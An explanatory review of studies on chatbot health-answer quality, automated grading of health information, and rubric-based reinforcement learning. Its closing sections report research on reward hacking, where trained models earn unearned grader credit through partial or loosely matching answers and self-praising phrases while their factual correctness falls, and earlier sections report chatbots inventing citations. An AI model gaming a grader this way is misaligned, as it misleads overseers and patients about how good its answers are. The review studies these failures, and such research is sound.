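A summary can overstate research even when all its figures are correct. Suppose a paper on the invented heart drug reports that patients who took it *had* fewer heart attacks. A summary might turn this into "the drug prevents heart attacks", which is no longer limited to the people in the trial, or into "people at risk should take the drug", which is a recommendation.

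Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They tested the newer models in March 2025. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80, so the instruction may have made the problem worse. Across different prompts, summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points.

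Expert human writers did better than the models at summarizing full articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. That comparison didn't include Claude.

A broad conclusion such as "the drug prevents heart attacks" is fair if several large trials agree, and readers want to know what a study means for them now. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified each conclusion. Their figures are best read as a measure of lost caution, which is relevant to the evidence criterion.

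For the best-known audit of chatbots' health answers, published in BMJ Open, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. They judged the content directly, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* also reports that the chatbots wrote with consistent confidence and few caveats.

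The audit can't show that half of all chatbot health advice is bad, though people often repeat that figure as if it did. The researchers chose subjects full of misinformation and wrote questions meant to push the models toward bad answers. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the example "Which supplements are best for overall health?", which assumes that some supplements are worth taking. The models were Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

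The results also varied a great deal within the audit. According to ScienceAlert, about a quarter of answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, and nutrition and athletic performance were the worst subjects. The chatbots gave highly problematic answers to 32% of open-ended questions but only 7% of closed ones. Most real questions are open-ended, so this part of the design may have made the chatbots look better than they would in ordinary use. (BMJ Group reports that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic. ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic at all, which fits the overall totals better.)

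A small study of newer models had milder results. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none contained potentially harmful advice. Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the flawed answers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave none, but with only 11 answers each, this could be luck. A chatbot that made such a mistake in one of every five answers on average would still make none in 11 answers about 9% of the time.

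### Sources that don't exist, and sources that don't support the answer

Tiller and colleagues also asked each chatbot for scientific references on 25 closed questions. The chatbots returned about 81% of the references requested, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The median completeness score was only 40%, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* from CIDRAP, a center at the University of Minnesota. Because of invented citations and other errors, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

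Later models have invented references too. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates of 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Most scoring systems treat that as a fault, but a patient is probably better off with no reference than with a fake one.

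*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no fabricated links in answers from four chatbots, although some genuine links had stopped working. Health agencies publish many pages about the HPV vaccine, and a link to one of them may be easier to get right than the details of a journal article.

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. Agnoli and colleagues used a program to compare statements in Google's AI Overviews with the pages they cited. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The program found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Human coders were more lenient on a sample of 100, so the researchers raised their estimate to 56.7%, with a confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8%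 were factual claims with no citation. About 9% of overviews had no citations, and the share rose to 17.6% for high-risk questions.

Well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. Overviews without sources scored about as well on the physicians' criteria as those with sources (40.4% and 39.2% for accuracy and completeness combined). Gemini, the model that writes the overviews, may rely mostly on its training and find links afterwards, but the researchers couldn't establish this. Giving credit for citations rewards answers that readers can check, but those answers may not be more accurate.

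The overviews' sources also differed from ordinary Google results. Only 44.4% of the top five results for a question were cited in its overview. The overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer government services and academic hospitals. The pages they cited scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility, including disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest.

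### Scores for information on treatment choices

The largest collection of scores for chatbot answers uses DISCERN. Whittaker and Sun combined 42 studies with a total of 86 tests. In 49 of those tests (57%), the average score was "good" or better, meaning at least 51 of 80 points. Scores were slightly higher for later tests and for more capable chatbots.

| Year of test | Less capable chatbots | More capable chatbots |
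|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| 2024 | 51.6 | 56.3 |

The confidence intervals for the two years overlap, so this is weak evidence of progress. Whittaker and Sun rated the certainty of all the studies as very low. Better answers tended to be harder to read, and only 10 of the 86 tests produced text below college reading level.

The scores for individual questions are more useful than the totals. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, a study of fasting and kidney disease, ChatGPT-5 scored 4.1 out of 5 for describing benefits and 4.4 for describing risks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.0 and 4.1. Both scored lowest on making clear when the information was produced, at 2.9 and 3.0. The next lowest scores were for pointing to further sources of information and for identifying the sources used in the answer.

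Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, found a similar weakness on sources. Two urologists scored answers from January 2026. (The paper's text gives January 2025, but its access dates and its use of ChatGPT 5.2 point to 2026.) Average scores were 61.0 for Copilot, 60.0 for ChatGPT 5.2, 56.5 for Gemini, 53.5 for Perplexity and 52.5 for Claude. The chatbots scored well on acknowledging that there are several treatments, but poorly on sources, uncertainty and what happens without treatment. The kidney study had fairly high scores for uncertainty, 4.2 and 4.4, so the weakness on uncertainty may depend on the subject or the raters.

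*Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026) reports lower scores from an even newer test. On July 1, 2026, the researchers tested four chatbots on phimosis, a condition in which the foreskin doesn't retract. The median score was 39 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 43 for Perplexity and 45 for Copilot, all in the "fair" range. The researchers typed in bare search terms such as "phimosis meaning", then scored every answer on all 16 questions, including those about treatment choices. A good definition would fail many of these questions, so the lower scores don't mean that chatbots got worse during 2026.

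*Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* removed the questionnaire's three questions about sources because chatbots don't routinely give references. Chatbots usually do badly on those questions, so removing them would tend to raise the average score.

### Costs, alternatives and conflicts of interest

None of these studies reports how often AI answers discuss costs, although news reviewers' most common complaint is that a story failed to discuss them. Neither DISCERN nor the screening study covered costs. The studies also report no pass rates for availability, novelty or disease-mongering.

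ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 on the DISCERN question about whether an answer makes clear that a patient may have more than one treatment choice. That question is easier to meet than the American news criterion on alternatives. The first invented answer about the heart drug failed the news criterion but would probably do well on the DISCERN question.

The most recent figure on conflicts of interest comes from Luo and colleagues, who found that none of the 60 answers they collected met the JAMA benchmarks for disclosure, authorship or dates. All 15 Perplexity answers and 14 of 15 Copilot answers met the attribution benchmark, but no answer from ChatGPT or Gemini did. The disclosure result is not very informative because the benchmarks date from the early web, when a page had an author and an owner who could declare an interest. It doesn't show whether the chatbots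 failed to mention that a drug's manufacturer had paid for a trial they cited. None of these studies measured that, although it is the part of the criterion that matters most to a patient.

### Why these figures can't be compared with those for news

American reviewers gave 35% of news stories a passing grade on harms, while GPT-3.5 fully matched 19 of 21 items on the harms of prostate screening. These results aren't directly comparable. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about harms and counted a match even if the answer didn't say how often a harm occurs. The journalists had no such prompt, and their reviewers expected them to include frequencies.

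The percentages also measure different things.

| Result | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|
| 35% of American news stories passed on harms | Stories to which the criterion applied |
| 72% full agreement with screening recommendations | Items checked across seven answers |
| 49.6% problematic in the BMJ Open audit | Answers to deliberately difficult questions |
| 54.2% for the accuracy of AI Overviews | Points available under physicians' criteria |
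| 56.7% of statements supported | Cited statements that a program could check |
| 57% "good" or better on DISCERN | Tests, each an average over several answers |

An AI Overview that earned half of its accuracy points might pass or fail the news criterion on harms, depending on which points it lost. A set of answers can average "good" on DISCERN even if several of them leave out a serious side effect. Studies that use the same unit may still treat irrelevant questions differently. News reviewers could mark a criterion "not applicable", but Luo and colleagues had no such option.

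The news stories and AI answers also covered different kinds of treatments. Journalists mostly wrote about new ones, whose harms and prices may be little known. Researchers often asked chatbots about established ones, for which guidelines and patient leaflets already contain most of the answer. A fair comparison would require the same raters to score news stories and AI answers about the same treatments, using identically worded criteria.

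The newest chatbot models named in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This review found no test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, though a search for each by name might find one. The September 2026 study is more recent, but it covers Google's search answers, which are shorter than most chatbot answers and may not come from the company's best model. Error rates from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026. The weakness on sources and dates may have lasted longer, since it appears in tests up to July 2026. The gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT on attribution suggests that this weakness also depends partly on how a company designs its product.

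## Can a language model do the grading?

Human reviewers can check only a small share of what chatbots write. A program that gave the same verdicts would allow much larger audits.

To test a grading program, researchers give it a text and one criterion and check whether it predicts the reviewers' verdict. This measures agreement with the reviewers, who can be wrong. If the program detects that a text left out a side effect but the reviewers missed the omission, the program is marked wrong.

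Most of these tests use HealthNewsReview.org's archive of 3,222 reviews. Few other collections contain so many expert verdicts on health writing, criterion by criterion.

### The early classifiers

Al-Jefri and colleagues looked up 2,246 reviewed stories and could still open the original text of 1,333. They used these to train classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples which words tend to go with which verdict. They trained separate classifiers for each criterion and tested them on about 135 stories they had set aside.

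They reported the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The two main classifiers were CatBoost and a support vector machine (SVM). CatBoost scored 0.82 on costs but only 0.55 on alternatives, while the SVM scored 0.72 and 0.64. Their highest scores were on news releases, at 0.94 and 0.91, but a program can score nearly as high there without reading anything.

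The SVM's news-release results were 94.12% for recall and 88.58% for precision. These figures fit a test set of 136 stories, of which reviewers had rated 128, or 94.12%, satisfactory. Suppose that a program answers "satisfactory" every time. It finds all of the satisfactory stories and none of the others. The published figures average the results for the two verdicts, weighted by how common each verdict is:

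recall = (0.9412 × 100%) + (0.0588 × 0%) = 94.12%

precision = (0.9412 × 94.12%) + (0.0588 × 0%) = 88.58%

The precision is 0.9412 squared because the SVM had learned to pass everything. BERT, an early language model the researchers tried for comparison, had learned to do the same.

The other published scores are also precise enough to calculate how many stories they are based on. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation.

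| Criterion and classifier | Published F1 | F1 for always giving the more common verdict | Stories with the rarer verdict that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| News release, CatBoost | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2 of 8 unsatisfactory |
| Costs, CatBoost | 0.82 | 0.66 | 14 of 32 satisfactory |
| Disease-mongering, SVM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 of 23 unsatisfactory |
| Alternatives, SVM | 0.64 | 0.40 | 29 of 60 satisfactory |

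Al-Jefri and colleagues warned that the news-release scores were unreliable because so few stories had failed. Their abstract still lists disease-mongering among the promising results, even though neither the SVM nor BERT found any of the 23 stories that reviewers had faulted. CatBoost flagged two stories, both wrongly. The score of 0.64 on alternatives is lower than 0.75 but reflects more skill.

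Afsana, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles*, trained classifiers on 1,720 stories and releases and reported accuracy of 84% to 90%, depending on the criterion. But accuracy can be high simply because most stories pass a criterion. In Schwitzer's table, 92% of stories passed the news-release criterion, so a program that passed every story would be 92% accurate on that criterion, above the whole reported range.

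They also deleted the numbers from each article before training, as did Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues (2022) in a study of three criteria. Without numbers, a classifier can't tell whether a story gave the absolute effect or only the relative one. Al-Jefri and colleagues replaced each number with the word "NUMBER", which shows that a figure was present but not what it meant. These programs could learn whether a story sounded as if it discussed costs or benefits, which was often enough to grade the costs criterion correctly.

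### What happens to "not applicable"?

Reviewers could give three verdicts but the classifiers only two, so Al-Jefri and colleagues changed "not applicable" to "unsatisfactory" for eight criteria. They changed it to "satisfactory" for the criteria on disease-mongering and news releases.

Under this rule, a story about the benefits of sleeping late fails on costs, just like a story that omits the price of an expensive drug. In Schwitzer's table, the rule would turn 291 "not applicable" verdicts on costs into failures, which would make up 21% of all failures. A grader would get no credit for correctly recognizing that costs were irrelevant to those stories.

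The rule probably also raised the scores on the cost criterion. A story about sleep and a drug story that omits the price both lack words about money, so a classifier can fail both without distinguishing between them.

On the news-release criterion, the rule changed "not applicable" to "satisfactory", so stories that reviewers couldn't check because they had no release counted as independent reporting. If the researchers had recoded Schwitzer's table this way, about 23% of the "satisfactory" verdicts on this criterion would have come from "not applicable".

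Afsana and colleagues dropped the "not applicable" verdicts instead. That gives cleaner labels but leaves out part of the task, because an automatic grader also has to decide whether a criterion applies. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether automated judges can recognize when they lack the basis for a verdict.

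### GPT-3.5's verdicts and its reasons

A chatbot doesn't need thousands of labeled stories, because a user can describe the criterion in a prompt. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy and explainability of using ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a standard prompt for each of nine criteria and had it rate all 3,222 stories and releases. Its F1 score was 0.824 on costs but below 0.5 on benefits, conflicts of interest and the quality of the evidence. It did worse than the older classifiers, which were trained on the reviewers' verdicts.

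Those low scores may be worse than they look if they are F1 scores for satisfactory verdicts. By that measure, a program that passed every story would score about 0.51 on benefits and 0.56 on evidence, given the pass rates in Schwitzer's table.

GPT-3.5 did much better on its explanations, which scored 2.90 out of 3 for consistency and 2.73 for relevance to the context. Their reading level suited people in late high school or early college. Liu and colleagues consider the explanations a strength that could help the public judge health news.

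The explanations could also make the errors more dangerous. Suppose a story reports that the invented heart drug "cuts heart attacks by 25%" and gives no other figure. A grader might rate it satisfactory on benefits because "the story gives a specific, measurable result from a large clinical trial". That explanation is true and fits the verdict, but a reviewer at HealthNewsReview.org would probably have failed the story for leaving out the absolute effect. A user who saw the explanation might feel less need to check the story than one who saw only the verdict.

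A better explanation would identify the sentence that led to the verdict. Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues built a system that highlighted one to six sentences in each story as evidence. In the heart drug example, highlighting "cuts heart attacks by 25%" could help a reader notice that the absolute effect was missing.

A model's quotations need checking too. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) used language models to find passages that might need expert review. The workflow produced 35,998 records, and a program found the quoted passage in the captured page text for 87% of them. A failed match could reflect a problem in capturing the page, but a reviewer can't rely on a quotation that isn't in the captured text. Even when the quotation is on the page, the grader's conclusion may be wrong.

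GPT-3.5's verdicts are a poor guide to how well a good model could grade in late 2026. In *Toward Trustworthy Health Information*, Sang and Dobolyi (2025) fine-tuned newer models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen series on the HealthNewsReview.org reviews. They describe their best model's performance as strong. Fine-tuning can teach a model the site's unwritten standards, such as how much detail on costs is enough, but also the reviewers' inconsistencies.

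### Newer models as raters

Tests of more recent models have mostly used DISCERN instead of the ten criteria. The most encouraging result comes from *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz, 2026). In May 2026, three oncologists and four models used DISCERN and three other quality measures to score transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about cancer immunotherapy. The oncologists' majority verdict was that 35 transcripts were adequate and 55 were not.

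ChatGPT-5.5 agreed closely with the oncologists (kappa = 0.82) and passed six of the 55 inadequate video transcripts. MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, passed 26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43. Gemini gave an average DISCERN score of 64.6, compared with 51.6 from the oncologists and 50.7 from both ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.8.

Blackman and colleagues (2026) had less success with three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3. They compared the models' DISCERN scores for 42 webpages with human scores from earlier studies and found weak to moderate agreement. The models rated bad pages too high and good pages too low. When the researchers had models score nine pages ten times each, the highest and lowest scores for the same page differed by 17.5 points on average, which can move a page from "fair" to "excellent". The largest difference was 43 points.

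The difference between the two studies may come partly from the human scores. Blackman and colleagues used scores from many research teams, each with its own raters, so even a perfect grader could not have agreed with all of them. Yaslikaya and colleagues used one panel throughout and averaged three runs of each model. But Blackman and colleagues found that averaging didn't improve agreement, so random variation between runs can't fully explain the disagreement between model and human scores.

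Better instructions help somewhat. *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* (2025) found that models did better when the prompt included scoring guidelines. Blackman and colleagues got only a modest improvement from adding guidance and scoring each question separately. For the ten criteria, the prompt could include HealthNewsReview.org's guidance for reviewers.

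### HealthBench and the physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test set with physician-written criteria, is a much larger test of graders and uses AI answers. Its full version has 5,000 conversations. A grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer earns points accordingly. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply more widely and cover things like sending people to emergency care or asking for missing information.

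OpenAI also had physicians decide whether answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each case being one answer judged on one criterion. Most cases had two physicians. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases.

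*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with openly available weights, on the same 29,511 cases. It had a macro F1 score, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight however common they are, of 0.698 against the physicians' labels. The physicians scored 0.672 against one another's labels, and GPT-4.1 had earlier scored 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, so Gemma had clearly learned more about grading these cases than the SVM had about grading news releases.

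Gemma therefore predicted a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician did. Because of how the comparison treats split verdicts, this doesn't mean Gemma has better medical judgment.

Suppose two physicians judge 100 answers and agree on 78. On each of the other 22, the grader has to match one physician and contradict the other, so it gets half credit for each, or 11 matches in total. To match the physicians as often as they match each other, it needs only 67 more matches from the 78 answers on which they agree.

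| | Physicians agree (78 answers) | Physicians split (22 answers) | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second physician | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Grader | 67 | 11 | 78 |

This grader "matches physicians" even though it contradicts both of them on 11 answers. Macro F1 is calculated differently, but it also gives the grader partial credit when the physicians disagree and gives the physicians none. An auditor would learn more from how often the grader is wrong when the physicians agree, since those are the clearest mistakes.

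The physicians' disagreements also limit what any grader can achieve. Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing a few harsh physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If the same is true of the ten criteria, telling raters where the user lives and what insurance the user has might improve agreement on costs more than choosing better raters.

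Model graders did less well in a smaller comparison. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested them on 52 of the original English cases. They scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. That is too few cases to overturn the larger result, but whether graders match physicians clearly depends on the cases and the physicians. On the Japanese answers, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

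Model size doesn't seem to matter much for grading. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, graded the same answers. Over 82,500 decisions, their average scores against two groups of physicians were 0.759 and 0.777.

### Different graders, different scores

Two graders can agree with physicians about equally well and still give very different totals if one tends to be too lenient and the other too strict. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared three graders, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1, on answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Gemma and Qwen graded the same set of answers, while the GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's own run of gpt-oss-120b.

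| Grader | All of HealthBench | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the detailed criteria and stricter on the general ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct its scores. A company could make its chatbot look 16 points better by switching the grader from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Comparisons between chatbots are meaningful only if the same grader scores them all, and even then the grader may score one of them too generously. Models can overrate their own answers, which researchers call self-enhancement bias.

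The gaps were smaller in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 graded Claude's answers on 1,797 criteria. Their average scores differed by less than 3%, and each model agreed with physicians about as well as it agreed with the other models (AC1 of 0.81 to 0.83). These models were stronger than the ones in the table, which may explain some of the difference.

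Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistake. Möller had two models review 182 cases and found that they agreed on 75.8%, with a kappa of 0.53. He treats this as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

Graders are also better at some criteria than others. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and having several models vote helped only a little. In the MeditronFO tests, clinicians and Gemma compared pairs of answers on five criteria. Gemma's kappa with the clinicians was 0.57 to 0.61 on four of them but 0.31 on safety, where the clinicians' agreement with one another was just as low. This suggests that the harms criterion may also be hard to grade reliably, although judging which of two answers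 is safer is harder than checking whether an answer gives the frequency of bleeding.

Criteria that combine several requirements cause another problem. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) studies this problem by splitting such criteria and grading each part. The news criterion on sources has two parts, which also need to be graded separately.

Graders also miss factual errors. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models check medical training examples, the models found three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. The sample was small, but a checklist makes such misses more likely if none of its items covers factual accuracy. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests this weakness by inserting errors into HealthBench answers and grading both versions. The three graders sometimes disagreed about a pair, with one scoring both versions equally and another scoring them differently.

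### Which criteria need outside knowledge?

Automated graders, like human reviewers, can't judge every criterion from the text alone. Al-Jefri and colleagues suggested looking up treatments in the guidelines from NICE, the British agency that advises on care, and searching sites such as EurekAlert for news releases. A language model with a search tool can now do both.

| Criterion | What the text can show | What a search could add |
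|---|---|---|
| Costs | Whether it gives a price | Whether the price is current and right for the user's country |
| Benefits | Whether it gives the absolute effect | Whether the figure matches the trial |
| Harms | Which harms it names and how often they occur | Serious harms that it omits |
| Evidence | How it describes the research | Later trials and reviews |
| Disease-mongering | How it describes the condition | How common and serious the condition is |
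| Sources and conflicts | Which sources and interests it names | Payments that it doesn't mention |
| Alternatives | Which treatments it compares | Better treatments that it omits |
| Availability | What it says about access | Whether regulators have approved the treatment |
| Novelty | Whether it claims to be new | Earlier versions of the same treatment |
| News release | Promotional wording, at most | The release itself |

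Without a search, the grader has to use what it learned in training. That may be enough for statins, but not for a drug approved last month. If a chatbot and its grader are the same model, they may also lack the same facts. The chatbot could omit a new safety warning, and the grader would not detect the omission.

Search can cause new errors. A grader might check a claim against the manufacturer's own website, so it should record which pages it used for a person to check. The search also has to match the date of the text. A treatment that was new in 2009 isn't new now, and a grader that ignored the date would fail a 2009 news story for correctly calling it new.

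Testing such a grader on the HealthNewsReview.org archive could also overstate how well it would grade new AI answers. The reviews were on the public web for years, and copies still exist. A grader with search could find the verdict it is supposed to predict, and a model without search may have seen it in training.

### Why results on news may not carry over

None of these studies tests whether a model grader can predict human verdicts on AI answers using the ten criteria. The HealthNewsReview.org tests apply those criteria to news stories and releases, while HealthBench applies different criteria to AI answers. Good results on both would be encouraging, but a grader could still fail when applying the ten criteria to AI answers.

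Al-Jefri and colleagues warned that their classifiers might not work even on social media posts or forums, because people write differently there. Language models handle changes in style better, but AI answers create new problems for them, such as invented references. Chatbots also write about the risks and benefits of almost anything in the same balanced tone, which could lead a grader to give an answer credit for points it doesn't cover.

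A grader's verdicts could be much less trustworthy on AI answers than on news stories, even if its error rates were the same on both. Suppose it catches 80% of texts that fail on costs and wrongly fails 20% of those that should pass. About 70 in 100 American news stories failed on costs. The grader would fail 62 of the 100 stories, and 56 of those verdicts, or 90%, would be right.

Now suppose that a chatbot usually gives prices, so only 10 in 100 of its answers should fail. The same grader would fail 26 answers and be right about only eight of them. An auditor who trusted the 90% figure from news would report more than twice as many failures as there were.

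## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checklist?

A grader's mistakes do more damage when a company uses the grades to train a chatbot as well as to audit it. If the grader counts "the price depends on your insurance" as a discussion of costs, some answers get too much credit in the audit. Training on those grades also makes the chatbot write that sentence more often.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who discussed the law in a 1997 article on audits of British universities.

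The journalists whose stories the review sites scored also had editors, readers and deadlines to think about, so the ten criteria had only a small influence on their work. When a model is being trained, the score may be the only thing that determines which answers become more common.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a number called a reward for each one, and shifts toward the kinds of answers that earned more. In mathematics, a program can often calculate the reward by checking the final result. Few health questions have one checkable result, so developers can use a checklist (researchers call it a rubric) and a grader that marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria:

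reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here g is 1 if the grader marks a criterion as met and 0 if not, and w is the weight, or importance, of that criterion. If a criterion concerns a fault, such as a false claim, the answer can earn the points by avoiding it. If all weights are equal and every criterion applies, the formula gives the total that Media Doctor calculated for news stories.

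The experiments described here used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%, their adjusted rewards are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes answers like the last one more likely and those like the first less likely.

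Training compares the answers in a group only with each other, so it reinforces the highest-scoring of the four even if all of them are bad. One vague sentence that satisfies one more criterion can give an answer the highest score. The rewards make such sentences more common even if the model never sees the checklist.

### When the grader gives credit wrongly

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another.

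Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited on 300 test questions. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so their estimates of wrong credits are conservative.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
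| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15% to 21% |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Highest HealthBench score | 29.3% | 31.9% |
| Final HealthBench score | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By the end of the run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the model's newly earned credit was credit that no panel member would have given. The model's HealthBench score rose at first, then lost about a fifth of that gain while the weak grader's scores kept rising. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in wrong credits of about 25 percentage points.

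Before training, the two graders' agreement with the panel differed by only nine points. Training made that difference much more important because it favors answers that a grader overrates. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to how reliably it will reward a model during training.

Some of the 15% to 21% for the strong grader may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers, the strong grader agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did (macro F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). The weak grader scored 76.3.

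Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from their medical and science runs into three kinds. The examples here illustrate these kinds using the invented heart drug.

| Kind of error | Share of wrong credits | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires the name and frequency of a side effect, and the answer only names it |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to state that the trial was randomized, and the answer calls it "rigorous" |
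| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a comparison with statins, and the answer discusses cholesterol |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both graders had instructions to fail a criterion unless an answer met every part of it, yet the most common specific error was accepting one part of a requirement and overlooking another. Graders would be prone to this error on the news criterion that covers both independent sources and conflicts of interest.

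These results don't prove that grading errors caused the model's later decline. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by adding a known bias to a grader. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench questions. Ordinary checklist training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader also gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves, training lowered the score to 36.1 instead.

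Self-praise also appears without a deliberate bonus. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an answer that includes "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a grader that the advice is relevant. In Wang and colleagues' HealthBench tests, however, the model never began to exploit a bonus for a particular format. They suspect it used that format too rarely for training to reinforce it.

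### When the checklist leaves something out

A better grader can't correct for a checklist that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training with the strong grader. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Judges from the same three model families preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions when they didn't use the checklist.

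The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

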